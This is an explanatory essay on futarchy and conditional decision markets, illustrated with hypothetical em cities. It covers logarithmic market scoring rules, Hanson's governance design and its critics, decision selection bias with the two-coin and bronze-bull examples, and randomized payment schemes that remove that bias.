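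Hanson's claim seems right for small favours. A zoning official can grant one firm an exemption without anybody knowing what it cost the city. In the auction, the same favour has to appear as a rule or constraint, and anyone with access to the bids can remove it, solve the problem again and see how much the total value rises. The claim seems less convincing for large favours, since a single rule can move more wealth than a thousand exemptions, and Hanson offers no comparison of corruption rates to support "far less". Futarchy, his proposed form of government by decision markets, would choose the auction's basic rules, but whoever controls the auctioneer would still decide whether to follow them.

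## How decision markets would choose a city's policies

An auction can allocate space for a cooling main, but it is a poor way to decide whether a city needs one, because tenants underbid for anything they share. Somebody has to estimate what the main is worth to the whole city, and how a given vibration limit or reserve price would affect the city. Hanson would get these estimates from speculators, who lose money when they are wrong. He first posted the idea in April 1996, and in *My Best Idea* (2026) he still expected it to have more impact than any of his others.

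### From a forecast to a choice

A prediction market trades contracts whose payment depends on a future event. Suppose a contract pays 1 if a city's main coolant pump fails this month and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who puts the chance of failure at 40% expects to profit by buying below 0.40 or selling above it. Engineers, insurers and tenants know different things, and each can profit by trading on what they know. Their trades move the price, which therefore serves as a running consensus forecast, as Chen and Pennock explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction* (2010). The forecast is only approximate, partly because traders may pay extra for a contract that pays out when a failed pump has left them short of money.

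A contract can also pay according to a quantity, and its price then forecasts that quantity. A decision market produces a separate forecast for each option. Say an em city is considering a new cooling trunk line and measures outcomes with a profit index that will end the year between 0 and 100. The exchange opens one market in contracts that pay the final value of the index if the city builds the line, and another in contracts that pay the final value if it doesn't. Once the city decides, the exchange cancels every trade in the market for the rejected option and returns the money.

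Suppose the prices settle at 62 if the line is built and 58 if it isn't. Someone who buys an "if built" contract at 62 gains 4 if the city builds the line and the index ends at 66, loses 7 if the city builds it and the index ends at 55, and gets the 62 back if the city doesn't build. Because of the refund, the buyer only has to consider what happens if the line is built. The gap between 62 and 58 means that speculators expect the line to add 4 points to the index, so the city builds it. The index has to be net of construction costs, since otherwise speculators would favour building almost any pipe.

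If *W* is the outcome measure, *N* the new policy and *Q* the status quo, the city adopts the policy when

$$E[W\mid N] > E[W\mid Q]$$

The exchange can get the same estimates without refunds by having people trade one conditional contract for another. If the city has an even chance of building the line, a contract that pays 1 if it builds is worth 0.5. If traders expect the index to be 62 with the line, a contract that pays the index if the city builds, and nothing otherwise, is worth half of that, or 31. Dividing 31 by 0.5 gives the forecast of 62.

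People can sometimes make a rough version of this comparison from ordinary prediction markets. *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) uses the example of Platner, a Democratic candidate who might have dropped out of an election. If a piece of news changes only the chance of dropping out, then

$$\Delta P(\text{win}) = \big[P(\text{win}\mid\text{drop})-P(\text{win}\mid\text{stay})\big]\,\Delta P(\text{drop})$$

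so the movements of the two prices reveal the difference in brackets. The article estimated that Platner was costing the party about 10 percentage points compared with an unknown replacement. The calculation goes wrong if the same news also changes the party's prospects in some other way. Conditional contracts make it unnecessary, because traders state the two forecasts directly.

In Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (2023), Hanson introduces the method with a company that might dismiss its chief executive. People trade the company's shares in two markets, one on condition that the executive leaves by the end of the quarter and the other on condition that the executive stays. Hanson wants directors and employees to be able to trade too. People usually worry that insider trading will lead ordinary investors to avoid a share because others know more about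 its value. Here, an insider can buy in one market and sell in the other, which reveals the insider's view of the decision but little about the company's overall value. For the trunk line, the most useful trader might be an engineer who has seen a similar one leak.

### Paying for the forecasts

Few residents would know enough about trunk lines to bet on one, and those who did would need somebody to bet against. Also, as Chen and Pennock explain, if all traders are rational and only want to make money, each should suspect that anyone willing to bet against them knows something they don't, so nobody trades. A city can avoid this by using an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. The program loses money to well-informed traders, and the city covers the loss in return for their information.

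The standard program grew out of a way of paying a single expert for a forecast. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, an expert who gave probability $r_i$ to the outcome that occurs receives $a + b\ln r_i$, where *a* and *b* are constants. Experts maximize their expected payment by reporting what they believe. If an expert believes that one of two outcomes has probability *p* but reports *r*, the expected payment depends on $p\ln r + (1-p)\ln(1-r)$, which is highest when $r = p$.

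*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) turns a scoring rule into a market by letting anyone replace the latest report. That trader receives what the new report earns and pays what the previous report earns. Each trader therefore settles with the one before, and the city pays only the difference between what the last and first reports earn, however many people trade.

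In practice, traders buy contracts instead of submitting reports. If they hold $q_i$ contracts that pay 1 in outcome *i*, the program keeps a running total of what they have paid, using the cost function

$$C(q)=b\,\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{q_i/b}$$

and charges each trader the increase in *C* that the trade causes. The current price of outcome *i* is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_{j} e^{q_j/b}}$$

Suppose *b* is 100 and there are two outcomes. Before any contracts are sold, both prices are 0.50. A trader who gives the first outcome a 60% chance buys contracts until its price reaches 0.60. That takes 100 ln(0.6/0.4), or about 40.5 contracts, and costs 100 ln 2.5 − 100 ln 2, or about 22.3. If the outcome occurs, the contracts pay 40.5, for a profit of 18.2; otherwise the trader loses the 22.3. If the true chance is 60%, the expected gain is about 2, and buying more contracts would reduce it.

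The city's largest possible loss is easy to work out. From even starting prices, the first report gives each of *n* outcomes a probability of 1/*n*, and the last report can at most give the true outcome a probability of 1. The difference is

$$b\ln 1 - b\ln\tfrac{1}{n} = b\ln n$$

which is about 69.3 for two outcomes when *b* is 100. The same program can run the trunk-line markets if it sells one contract that pays the index divided by 100 and another that pays the remainder of 1. The city needs a copy of the program for each branch, but it refunds one branch in full, so it still can't lose more than 69.3.

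A larger *b* makes research more worthwhile, because a trader can bet more before the price reaches their estimate, but it also raises the city's maximum loss. If *b* is too small, a few contracts move the price a lot. Chen and Pennock call setting *b* "more art than science". *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* proposes that *b* should reflect how much the question matters, and that a sponsor might lower it once key facts become public. By that standard, a *b* of 100 would be far too low for a trunk line worth millions. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson suggests subsidies averaging about a third of the value that proposals add. But an em city would have a reason to pay less than the information is worth, because rival cities could read the published prices and copy its decisions for free.

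Policies also interact. The trunk line might be worth more if the city relaxed its vibration limit, so traders would want to bet on one event given another. Hanson proves that only the logarithmic rule lets them do this without shifting the estimated chance of the condition. Under this rule, a bet that profits will be high if the city builds the line doesn't change the forecast of whether the city will build it. For a fixed *b*, the maximum subsidy for forecasts of every combination is no higher than for the separate questions. But ten yes-or-no proposals have 1,024 combinations, and in the worst cases updating the prices is NP-hard, as is finding an auction's winning bids.

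### The rules of futarchy

Futarchy would put decision markets at the centre of a city's government, rather than limit them to a few engineering questions. An elected legislature would define success, and speculators would pick the policies. Hanson (2000) set out the design in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, which he kept revising and published in a journal in 2013. He assumes that democracies fail largely because they make poor use of available information, that speculative markets are the best institutions for gathering it, and that people can tell afterwards whether a nation has done well.

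The legislature starts with something like GDP and adds to it, perhaps including health, leisure or the environment. One simple version takes the square root of GDP in each period and averages it over the indefinite future, discounting by a few percent a year. Growth from 100 to 121 then counts as much as growth from 400 to 441, so a given gain matters more when people are poor. Several agencies measure the outcome separately, and the official figure is the median of their results, which makes it harder to corrupt.

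Traders can't wait indefinitely for a bet to be settled, so Hanson suggests defining total welfare as a combination of this year's welfare and total welfare as officials will define it next year. He would also pay winners in index-fund shares or inflation-indexed bonds, since traders won't lock money away for long in an asset that earns nothing. This would matter greatly to ems, because in an economy that doubles every three weeks, a trader who held cash for a year would miss a rise of more than 100,000-fold in the value of investments.

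Anyone may propose a policy by paying a fee, which compensates for the attention that proposals take up. Hanson's example is a fee of $100,000, with ten times that back if the policy passes. In *Futarchy Details* he prefers to auction proposal slots, perhaps one a day or one a week, and to pay the proposer of a successful policy about a third of what the market estimates it is worth. He would start with a smaller fraction, to avoid overpaying for the obvious improvements that people would propose first.

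A proposal passes if speculators clearly expect welfare to be higher with it than without it. In the 2007 version of the paper, "clearly" might mean that the gap between the two prices is at least twice the bid-ask spread in each market, on average, in each of two consecutive weeks. The spread is the difference between the best offers to buy and to sell. In the trunk-line markets, the gap of 4 points is enough if both spreads are 1.5 points, but not if both are 2.5. Hanson now favours a statistical model that separates real price differences from noise.

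A popular proposal can fail because speculators expect it to pass eventually. Suppose they expect the city to approve the trunk line next month if it doesn't do so now. The "if not" price then reflects a city that gets its line a month late, and the gap might shrink from 4 points to almost nothing. *Futarchy Details* suggests that the city first consider committing to shelve the line for a long time if it fails in the coming round. That commitment would restore the full gap.

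Several safeguards limit what the markets can do. A second set of markets forecasts welfare as the legislature will define it a year later, and a proposed policy is rejected if traders clearly expect it to do harm by that later definition. For example, if the current definition leaves out noise and a proposal would make part of the city unbearably loud, a trader can bet that the legislature will add noise within the year, and so block the proposal before the legislature acts. Courts strike down policies that violate constitutional rights or substantially change how officials measure welfare. They also strike down definitions of welfare written to favor a particular policy, for example by adding a large bonus if a certain road exists.

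Most decisions are too small to measurably change national welfare. Hanson would therefore let the markets approve subordinate systems with their own measures, rules and fees. For example, a cooling authority could judge pipes by the cost of removing a unit of heat, as long as speculators expected the authority to benefit the city. The basic rules can then be slow and cautious, because speculators can approve faster ones for the subordinate systems.

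An em city would need much faster decision markets. To a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, two consecutive weeks of prices take 38 years, and the veto's one-year horizon is a millennium. Dividing both by a thousand gives a price test of about 20 minutes, ten for each week, and a horizon of just under nine hours. Those times might suit a rule about virtual offices, but machines would not build a trunk line any faster, and nobody could tell within nine hours whether it had been worth building.

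In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson calls redistribution the hardest problem he knows of. Imagine an organisation with $100 of capital whose outcome measure is total investment. Somebody offers to invest another dollar in exchange for 60% of the ownership. Total investment would rise by a dollar, so speculators may approve the deal even though the existing owners would lose more than half of what they had. A clan could make an em city a similar offer, with a small cooling plant in place of the dollar. Speculators might reject the offer if they thought such deals would frighten off later investors, but Hanson isn't confident of that. He considers letting the city adopt deeper rules early on to forbid certain kinds of redistribution, but he doesn't settle on how those rules should work.

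### Advice or command

The natural way to begin is to let officials consult a decision market without binding them to its result. Hanson recommends trying this on small matters, such as hiring or whether a project will meet its deadline. Officials could overrule the market if they thought the profit index missed something important, but they could also quote the price only when it supported what they wanted to do. Hanson cites case studies in which governments used academic experts to justify policies they had already chosen, and officials could use market prices in the same way.

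An advisory market may also attract less information. If traders believe that officials will reject the trunk line whatever the market price, they expect a refund on every "if built" trade and have no reason to find out whether the line would work. Under a binding rule, a trader who can persuade others that the line is a good idea can get it built and collect the winnings. Hanson also prefers binding markets because, when an official has private information, traders have to guess what the official's decision would reveal about that information. This can lead to decision selection bias, a gap between an option's price and its true expected effect.

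The decision rule can be mechanical. In Hanson's corporate example, the company's charter requires the board to dismiss the chief executive if the best offer to buy shares in the "dismiss" market is above the best offer to sell in the "keep" market for 90% of the last week of the quarter. Ordinary employees can trade anonymously, so a junior worker can bet against the boss without fear, but the chief executive must trade under their own name.

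Binding markets also turn mistakes in the outcome measure directly into policy. Suppose the trunk line's 4-point advantage comes from an accounting rule that postpones the cost of repairs. An official with discretion might notice and refuse to build it, but under a binding rule the city has to build unless speculators expect someone to correct the accounts in time. A pipe buried through the centre of an em city would then be expensive to remove. Binding decisions therefore make most sense where the measure is reliable and mistakes are cheap to reverse.

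### What an em city would try to maximise

For em clans and cities, Hanson envisions measuring outcomes by profit or long-term influence, whereas his design for nations has an elected legislature and a broad measure of welfare. Profit is practical because a city with investors already measures it. If the city's shares trade, their price also reflects expected profits far into the future, so a decision market can settle bets using the share price soon after a decision, rather than years later when the profits are known.

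Competition would probably push in the same direction. A city that chooses policies for profit has more to reinvest than one that also pays for quiet parks and comfortable retirements, so it grows faster unless the parks and retirements attract workers or capital. If these differences in growth outweigh luck, and residents don't care much which kind of city they live in, cities with broad measures could soon hold a small share of the economy even if nobody is persuaded to abandon those measures.

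Profit reflects residents' interests only to the extent that they pay, work or might leave. Humans and retired ems who own shares would benefit only as investors. Retirees run slowly and cost very little, but their hardware takes up space. If moving it to a hotter, less reliable district raised the index by half a point, speculators would have to favour the move, however much the retirees disliked it. Spurs are in an even weaker position, because a spur that ends this afternoon can't move to another city or collect a dividend. Its experience affects profit only through its work and its clan's willingness to send more spurs.

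In his conversation with Clearer Thinking, Hanson mentions the price of citizenship as another possible measure for a city. It would reflect demand to live there, but mainly the demand of newcomers at the margin. A city can also raise the price by admitting fewer of them, as homeowners raise house prices by restricting construction.

Long-term influence is a better measure of success for a clan than for a company, because a clan's members presumably want it to last. A clan might, for instance, use its expected share of the world's wealth. But shares always add up to 100%, so a plan to sabotage a rival could raise a clan's share as much as a plan to work better. Two profit-seeking cities can both gain by trading with each other, but two clans can't both increase their shares unless someone else's share falls.

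A city that measures its residents' welfare must also decide how to count copies. Hanson already considers births and migration among the most difficult choices for a nation, and an em city could double its population in an afternoon. Suppose a million ems have a welfare of 10 each, and a policy would create a million more while lowering everyone's welfare to 6. Total welfare would rise from 10 million to 12 million, so a city that maximises the total would adopt the policy, even though average welfare would fall from 10 to 6. A city that maximises the average would reject it, but might approve of ending the worst-off ems.

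Market prices also don't account for disasters that would destroy the exchange. Suppose an aggressive trade policy would raise the index from 62 to 68 but carry a 10% chance of a war that wipes out the city. Traders can collect only if the city survives, so they would price the policy at 68, although its expected value is 0.9 × 68 = 61.2 if a destroyed city scores zero. Hanson suggests that the official measure include an after-the-fact estimate of how much risk of destruction the city ran. This correction would be essential for em cities if Hanson is right about their big wars.

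He would protect basic rights in a similar way, by having officials count violations and give them a large negative weight, with courts as a second defence. This only helps those whose rights somebody decides to count. In the same paper, Hanson notes that a government could give more weight to outcomes favoured by groups able to overthrow it, in order to placate them. A few slow retirees could not demand this, but a powerful clan could, and it might take control of the measure altogether.

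### Whether values can be separated from beliefs

Futarchy needs people to agree on a written measure before speculators can trade. The economist Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's, doubted in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007) that values and beliefs "can be so easily separated". He expected futarchy to work only on a very partial basis. In his view, democracy matters less for finding the best policies than for letting people express themselves and keeping up public morale and cohesion. He also thought Hanson was too ready to believe that all meaningful claims come down to precise statements of fact.

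Questions of fact and value can be hard to separate, as when a legislature decides how much weight to give the end of a spur. Hanson expects ems to see it as mere forgetting, and a legislature that agreed would give it no weight. One that saw it as a death would count billions of deaths a day. Which view is right depends partly on facts, such as how much of what a spur thinks and feels survives in other copies, and partly on whether that kind of survival is what matters. Speculators can forecast how many spurs a policy would create, but no later measurement can settle a bet on whether ending them is bad.

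Hanson expects a legislature to start with a crude measure and revise it. Anyone who wanted a change would point to real or hypothetical choices that the current measure gets wrong. Opponents would do the same for the proposed measure, and representatives would decide which errors were more acceptable. This procedure is sensible, and in proposing it Hanson partly concedes Cowen's point, since people would discover what they value by looking at what their measure leads to.

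In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson responds to the writer Sunil Suri, who had asked whether a society could or should agree on one value to pursue. Hanson says that, according to standard decision theory, anyone who acts consistently must in effect combine all their values into a single scale, so any consistent government must do the same. But a person can have such a scale without being able to write it down. A parliament can reject a policy because most members find it repugnant, even if none of them could have listed the reason in advance. Under futarchy, the legislature has to put that reason into the welfare measure before the bets close, or rely on traders to foresee that it will add the reason later.

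Suri also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of an indicator to become unreliable once people try to maximise it. Hanson points out that politicians already game votes, the indicator used in elections, and he is right that no system escapes the problem. But voters can punish a government for a harm that nobody thought to measure, whereas a profit index stays high despite such a harm until someone changes the index's definition.

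Another common worry is that futarchy would neglect whatever is hard to measure, as teachers may neglect everything outside the test if their pay depends on test scores. Hanson thinks this comparison is misleading, because teachers dislike having their pay depend on noisy measures and can choose where to put effort that nobody sees. Speculators only forecast the final number, and they can tolerate noise if they make many small bets. A city could therefore include rough measures of beauty or comfort, for example by having independent commissions rank city centres and taking the median. This handles noise well but does little about bias. If every commission consisted of fast, successful ems, the median would reflect their taste in city centres.

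Hanson would find it harder to answer Cowen's point about morale with a better measure. The paper argues that voters could express themselves just as well by voting on values alone, and that news outlets needn't confront people with the reasoning behind the prices. That may be enough for citizens who mainly want to signal what they care about, but it offers less to those who want a say in the decision itself and whose loyalty to the city depends on having one.

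The objection is weakest in a city run purely for profit, because its investors already agree on the measure. But residents whom the measure leaves out can't vote to change it, and the veto markets can't help them either. Those markets block a policy only if traders expect whoever defines the measure to regret it, and investors may never regret moving the retirees.

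## Whether market prices show what a policy would cause

The trunk line passed its market test by 4 points, perhaps because traders expected the pipe to raise the city's profits, or because they expected the city to build it only in a good year. Suppose the finance office sees next quarter's orders before anyone else and approves big projects only when orders are strong. A decision to build is then a sign that orders are strong, so traders will pay more for an "if built" contract even if they think the pipe is useless.

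Statisticians have separate notation for the two quantities involved:

$$E[W\mid N] \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[W\mid do(N)]$$

The exchange refunds trades on policy *N* if the city doesn't adopt it, so prices tend towards $E[W\mid N]$, the average outcome in the situations where the city adopts *N*. To choose well, the city needs $E[W\mid do(N)]$, the average outcome if somebody imposed *N* regardless of the situation.

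### Choices that carry news

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example in which traders bet on whether North Korea will attack the United States with a nuclear weapon if Hillary Clinton wins the 2016 election, and whether it will if Jeb Bush wins. Everyone agrees that the winner does not affect the risk, and that seven scenarios are equally likely. Kim Jong-un stays in power in four of them. Clinton wins two of those four and Bush wins the other two, and North Korea attacks in one of each candidate's two scenarios. In the remaining three, a rival overthrows Kim and North Korea does not attack. Clinton wins one of those three and Bush wins two.

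An attack therefore happens in one of Clinton's three scenarios and one of Bush's four. The market prices the risk at 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, so voters who relied on these prices would elect Bush, even though the actual risk is 2/7 whoever they elect. The false difference disappears if traders bet separately on the cases with and without Kim. But somebody has to list every such influence beforehand, and ten yes-or-no influences would require 1,024 pairs of markets.

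The error is a case of decision selection bias, which Hanson says he discussed in a talk as early as 1999. His standard example is a board that might dismiss its chief executive. *Decision Selection Bias* uses a continuous range of possible share values, but a version with two possibilities works the same way. Suppose the board has seen the latest sales figures and traders haven't. Traders think weak and strong sales are equally likely.

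| | Share value if dismissed | Share value if kept |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sales | 80 | 50 |
| Strong sales | 100 | 110 |
| Average of the two | 90 | 80 |
| Market price if the board acts on the figures | 80 | 110 |

Given what traders know, dismissing the executive is better by 10. But they expect the board to dismiss the executive only if sales are weak, so an "if dismissed" share is worth 80, and to keep the executive only if sales are strong, so an "if kept" share is worth 110. The prices therefore favour keeping the executive by 30. A board that acts on the sales figures still does well, but it would make a mistake if it treated the prices as independent evidence and followed them instead.

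Hanson designed his example as a worst case, in which the board knows the exact truth and the two share values are related in an unlucky way. He drew many other relationships between the values and found that the prices rarely pointed to the wrong choice, but the drawings can't show which relationships are common among real decisions. In *Conditional Markets*, the slides of a 2002 talk, Hanson connected the bias to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to make a choice because it would be good evidence of something it can't affect.

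### Two coins

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in 2025 that letting the prices make the decision instead of the board doesn't work either. The argument uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, which is 59% likely, or always lands tails. Traders can buy contracts on each coin. A day before the market closes, the organiser reveals whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. At the close, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and refunds all trades on the other coin.

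Coin A is the better choice given what traders know at the start. But someone who buys a contract on B at any price below $1 can't lose, as long as traders react to news about which coin B is. If the buyer pays $0.90 and B turns out to be the heads coin, its price rises towards $1, the organiser flips it, and the buyer gains 10 cents. If B is the tails coin, its price collapses, the organiser flips A, and the buyer gets the 90 cents back.

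Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, allowed for such failures. Let α be the chance that the market picks the wrong coin after the reveal. The early price of B is then

$$U=\frac{0.59(1-\alpha)}{0.59(1-\alpha)+0.41\,\alpha}$$

which is about 0.96 if α is 5%.

Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold, a prediction-market site, and traders soon pushed coin B to 90%. By Hanson's formula, that price fits an α of about 14%. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, another user created derivative markets on the two coins to try to correct the price, but the large gap remained.

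Dynomight accepted that the prices were right by the close, because traders knew by then what coin B was. Waiting for the reveal gives a chance of heads of 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%, which is better than choosing either coin beforehand. So only somebody who acted on the early prices would be worse off. The newsletter also objected that the set-up was artificial, because traders knew the exact odds and knew that the truth about one option would be revealed before the decision. It compared the flaw to gerrymandering, which can distort an election without discrediting elections in general. Bailey's market is good evidence that traders respond to the refund rule as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show how many real policies resemble coin B.

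Dynomight then changed the rules so that the wrong price could last until the close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes at once. If it is 2, the organiser reveals coin B. Otherwise nothing happens, so the close and the reveal are equally likely to come first.

Suppose B has the higher price until a reveal. Half the time the market closes first and the organiser flips B. The other half of the time the reveal comes first, and the organiser flips B only if it is the heads coin. The chance of flipping B is

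$$0.5 + 0.5\times 0.59 = 0.795$$

and the chance of flipping B and getting heads is

$$0.5\times 0.59+0.5\times 0.59=0.59$$

The holder of a contract on B pays for it only if the organiser flips B, so the contract is worth 0.59/0.795, or about 0.74. That is more than the 0.60 for coin A, so B does have the higher price, as assumed. If the market closes before the reveal, the organiser flips B, the worse coin, because its price is higher.

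The loss here is only one percentage point because the coins are so similar, but it can be much larger. If *p* is the chance that B is the heads coin, the same reasoning gives a price of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is above 0.60 whenever *p* is above about 0.43, so the market could pick a coin with a 45% chance of heads over one with a 60% chance. Among real policies, the bias would favour a gamble over a dependable repair if news about the gamble was due before the decision. A proposer could even create the bias by announcing that important test results would arrive before the decision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* is about organisations that choose proposals by their effect on the price of a digital asset. It concludes that human reviewers have to screen proposals for ways of raising the price without adding value.

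### Price, then news, then decision

Hanson agrees that the prices in both coin markets are badly biased, but he says the bias arises only when traders set a price, news then comes out, and somebody makes a decision that depends on the news. He advises avoiding this sequence. If the price already reflects the news when the city decides, traders learn nothing more from the decision. His remedies aim to bring the news forward, shorten the time between price and decision, or make the decision depend on something other than news.

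Letting insiders trade gets their information into prices sooner. In the example of the chief executive, a director who has seen weak sales can trade until the prices are 80 and 50, which is the correct comparison. But an insider may care more about the decision than about trading profits. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a hiring committee member who misstates the odds that one candidate will accept a job elsewhere, to help another candidate. An official whose clan wants the trunk line has a similar motive. Insiders also can't trade on something that nobody knows yet, such as the result of a stress test that ends next week.

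If the city announces exactly when it will decide, traders need not worry about later news. Hanson would measure prices over a short period announced in advance, and pay more for information just before it starts so that traders reveal what they are holding back. In the harder coin market, an organiser who promised to close at noon and reveal nothing before then would get a price of 0.59 for B. However, this conflicts with Hanson's 2007 version of futarchy, which requires a price gap to last for two consecutive weeks. Prices at the start of that period are set before two weeks of news. A long test makes it harder to sway a decision with a brief burst of trading, but also leaves more room for selection bias.

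If nobody knows the best moment to decide, Hanson suggests offering "wait" as a third option at every possible decision time. The "wait" contract pays according to the eventual result, whichever coin the organiser later flips. In the harder coin market, flipping A now is worth 0.60 and flipping B now is worth 0.59. Waiting has a 50% chance of bringing the news in time, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.836, or about 0.72. The market correctly favours waiting, and because "B now" leaves no time for news, the price of B is no longer inflated. This seems to be the neatest solution to the coin problem, but each round needs its own markets and subsidies, and every decision to wait refunds the bets of people who had researched the other options.

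### Rejecting good proposals at random

Random decisions are the most thorough remedy, because a dice roll reveals nothing about the year's orders or anything else. In 2006 Hanson imagined officials who roll two dice before a decision. If both show a one, a 1 in 36 chance, they flip a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Contracts that pay only when the coin is flipped give unbiased forecasts for both options. In these markets, B would cost 0.59 and A 0.60.

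Adopting bad policies at random would be harmful, so Hanson now proposes that the city instead randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. He expects this to give good forecasts of what happens if a proposal is not adopted, but admits that forecasts of what happens if it is adopted could still be biased. One of his readers asked whether the contracts would have to be conditional on the decision having been random, and it seems that they would. If the market accepts 500 of 1,000 proposals and the city then rejects 25 of those at random, only 25 of the 525 rejections are random. An ordinary contract conditional on rejection would still mostly reflect proposals that the market had turned down for a reason.

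The 5% rule becomes much more useful if the "if not" contract pays only after a random rejection. Both prices then apply to proposals that had already won approval. If approval is good news about orders, it raises both prices equally, so the gap between them reflects only the pipe's effect. But this wouldn't fix the harder coin market if B were the proposal and A the status quo. B would still cost 0.74 and A 0.60, because the news there concerns the proposal itself. The city would need random rejections to handle news about general conditions, and either good timing or fully random choices to handle news about the proposal.

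### When traders are the source of the news

In his remedies, Hanson seems to assume that the news comes from outside the market, from a board or an organiser. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, published on LessWrong in January 2026, argues that a market can produce the bias by itself. Its main example is a plan to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. An em city might consider a similar monument when its profit index is equally likely to be 70, in a good year, or 50, in a bad one, and the monument would lower the index by 2 points in either case.

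Because trades in an "if built" contract are refunded if the city doesn't build the monument, traders' earnings depend only on what happens in the cases where it does, whether or not the monument causes it. Hanson and his critics agree about this.

It then assumes that each trader has only a vague idea of how the coming year will go, and can learn something about what the others think from a policy's approval. This is plausible for most questions worth putting to a market. If everyone already knew how the year would go, they would learn nothing about it from the approval, but they would also have less need of a market.

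The next premise is that the market approves monuments more often in good years. Suppose it approves them in 60% of good years and 40% of bad ones. A good year then has a 60% chance if the city builds and a 40% chance if it doesn't, and the prices are

$$\text{if built: } 0.6\times70+0.4\times50-2=60$$

$$\text{if not: } 0.4\times70+0.6\times50=58$$

The city builds a monument that makes it 2 points poorer. The post says that traders' beliefs can create this pattern. If they think only a confident city builds monuments, they will pay more for "if built" contracts when they are optimistic, which makes approval more likely in good years. Economists call this a sunspot equilibrium, in which a belief with no basis becomes true because people act on it. Such beliefs could also work against useful policies. For example, speculators might reject emergency spending because approval would suggest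 that a crisis was coming.

Finally, the post argues that nobody can profit by correcting the mistake. Someone who knows that the monument is wasteful and sells "if built" contracts at 57 will lose 3 on average, because the contracts are worth 60. The shared belief even saves traders money, because a trader with bad news about the year can bet mainly on the option that the news makes more likely instead of tying up funds in both.

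The premise about good years is the weakest. The post's mathematical model assumes that approval is correlated with good years, without deriving this from how people trade. Suppose prices are public, the closing time is known, and just before the close traders put the chance of a good year at *q*. They should then expect an index of 50 + 20*q* without the monument and 48 + 20*q* with it. Everyone can see the prices that determine the decision, so traders learn nothing more about the year from approval, and "if built" contracts should cost 2 less than "if not built" contracts whatever *q* is. The monument can win approval only if traders still expect other people's information to move the prices before the close, which is Hanson's sequence with the news coming from other traders.

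A trader whose own purchase would tip the decision also can't treat approval as a sign that somebody else knows better. Anders_H had concluded in 2015 that an absolute promise to follow the market's price would definitely solve the problem. That seems right if trading settles at the end, once everybody has responded to the last price. If traders wait and all trade in the final second, some bias could remain. The post is right that the bias can arise without a secretive official, but it doesn't show that bad decisions would be the normal result.

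The post admits that its evidence from real markets is thin. In the mid-2000s, employees at Ford traded contracts on whether customers would like a new car feature if the company tested it. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that even low-priced contracts were priced far too high. The post suggests that traders took a decision to test a feature as a sign that it had some merit. But the economists learned that some features never went to customers, and that Ford may have cancelled those trades. Traders who expected a refund would have had little reason to push the price of a hopeless feature's contract down to zero.

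The post also argues that randomisation can't help, which is correct for contracts that pay after every approval. If the city decides 5% of cases by a coin flip, the approval rates in the example only move from 60% and 40% to 59.5% and 40.5%, and the monument still has the higher price, by 1.8 points. Half of all decisions would have to be random before its advantage disappeared. But if the "if not" contract pays only when the city randomly rejects an approved monument, it is worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62, against 60 for building, so the city doesn't build.

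But when contracts pay only in rare random cases, traders may have to tie up money for bets that will probably be refunded, and someone who wants a particular decision can push its price at little risk. An exchange could reduce the first problem by running a thousand markets together and announcing that only one, chosen at random, will count. Traders could then use the same money to back their bets in all of them.

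### Paying for honest forecasts

Computer scientists have studied a related problem, in which an expert knows the truth but earns more by hiding it. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers the market rates as more likely to finish on time. The prices are 60% for A and 80% for B, and an expert believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. If the expert honestly raises A's price to 70%, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer. The expert then collects the reward for correcting A's price, and the exchange cancels the false bet on B. The expected reward is about 2.2 under the logarithmic rule with *b* set to 100.

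Another trader who knew better could push B's price back up, so the trick works best for the last person to trade. Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that no scoring rule can fully remove this incentive when several experts report in turn and the manager always picks the option that looks best. With a single expert, the manager can at least get an honest answer about which option is best. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still cites their result as one reason using markets to make decisions is hard.

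Chen and colleagues extended the proof to every decision rule that gives some option no chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that the manager will never choose, nothing that happens can show which of them is right, so no payment can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief.

They also found a way around the problem. The manager gives every option some chance and divides each reward by the chance of the option chosen. If option *a* has probability $d_a$ and a forecast for it would normally earn a score *s*, its expected reward is

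$$d_a\times\frac{1}{d_a}\times s=s$$

The chance that the manager picks each option cancels out, so experts earn the same on average whichever option they steer them towards. Experts then earn the most by forecasting honestly for every option.

The same payments also correct selection bias. Suppose the organiser of the coin market flips the higher-priced coin 95% of the time and the other coin 5% of the time, and scales gains and losses in this way. Someone who pays 0.90 for B no longer gets a free refund if it is the tails coin. There is a 5% chance that the organiser flips it anyway, and the loss is then 20 times as large. The buyer's expected result is

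$$0.59\times0.10-0.41\times0.90=-0.31$$

and the price has to fall to 0.59 before the buyer breaks even. The LessWrong post claims that no payment scheme can both reward knowledge of what a policy causes and let anybody act on it. This one does both, at least with traders who don't mind risk and have no stake in the decision.

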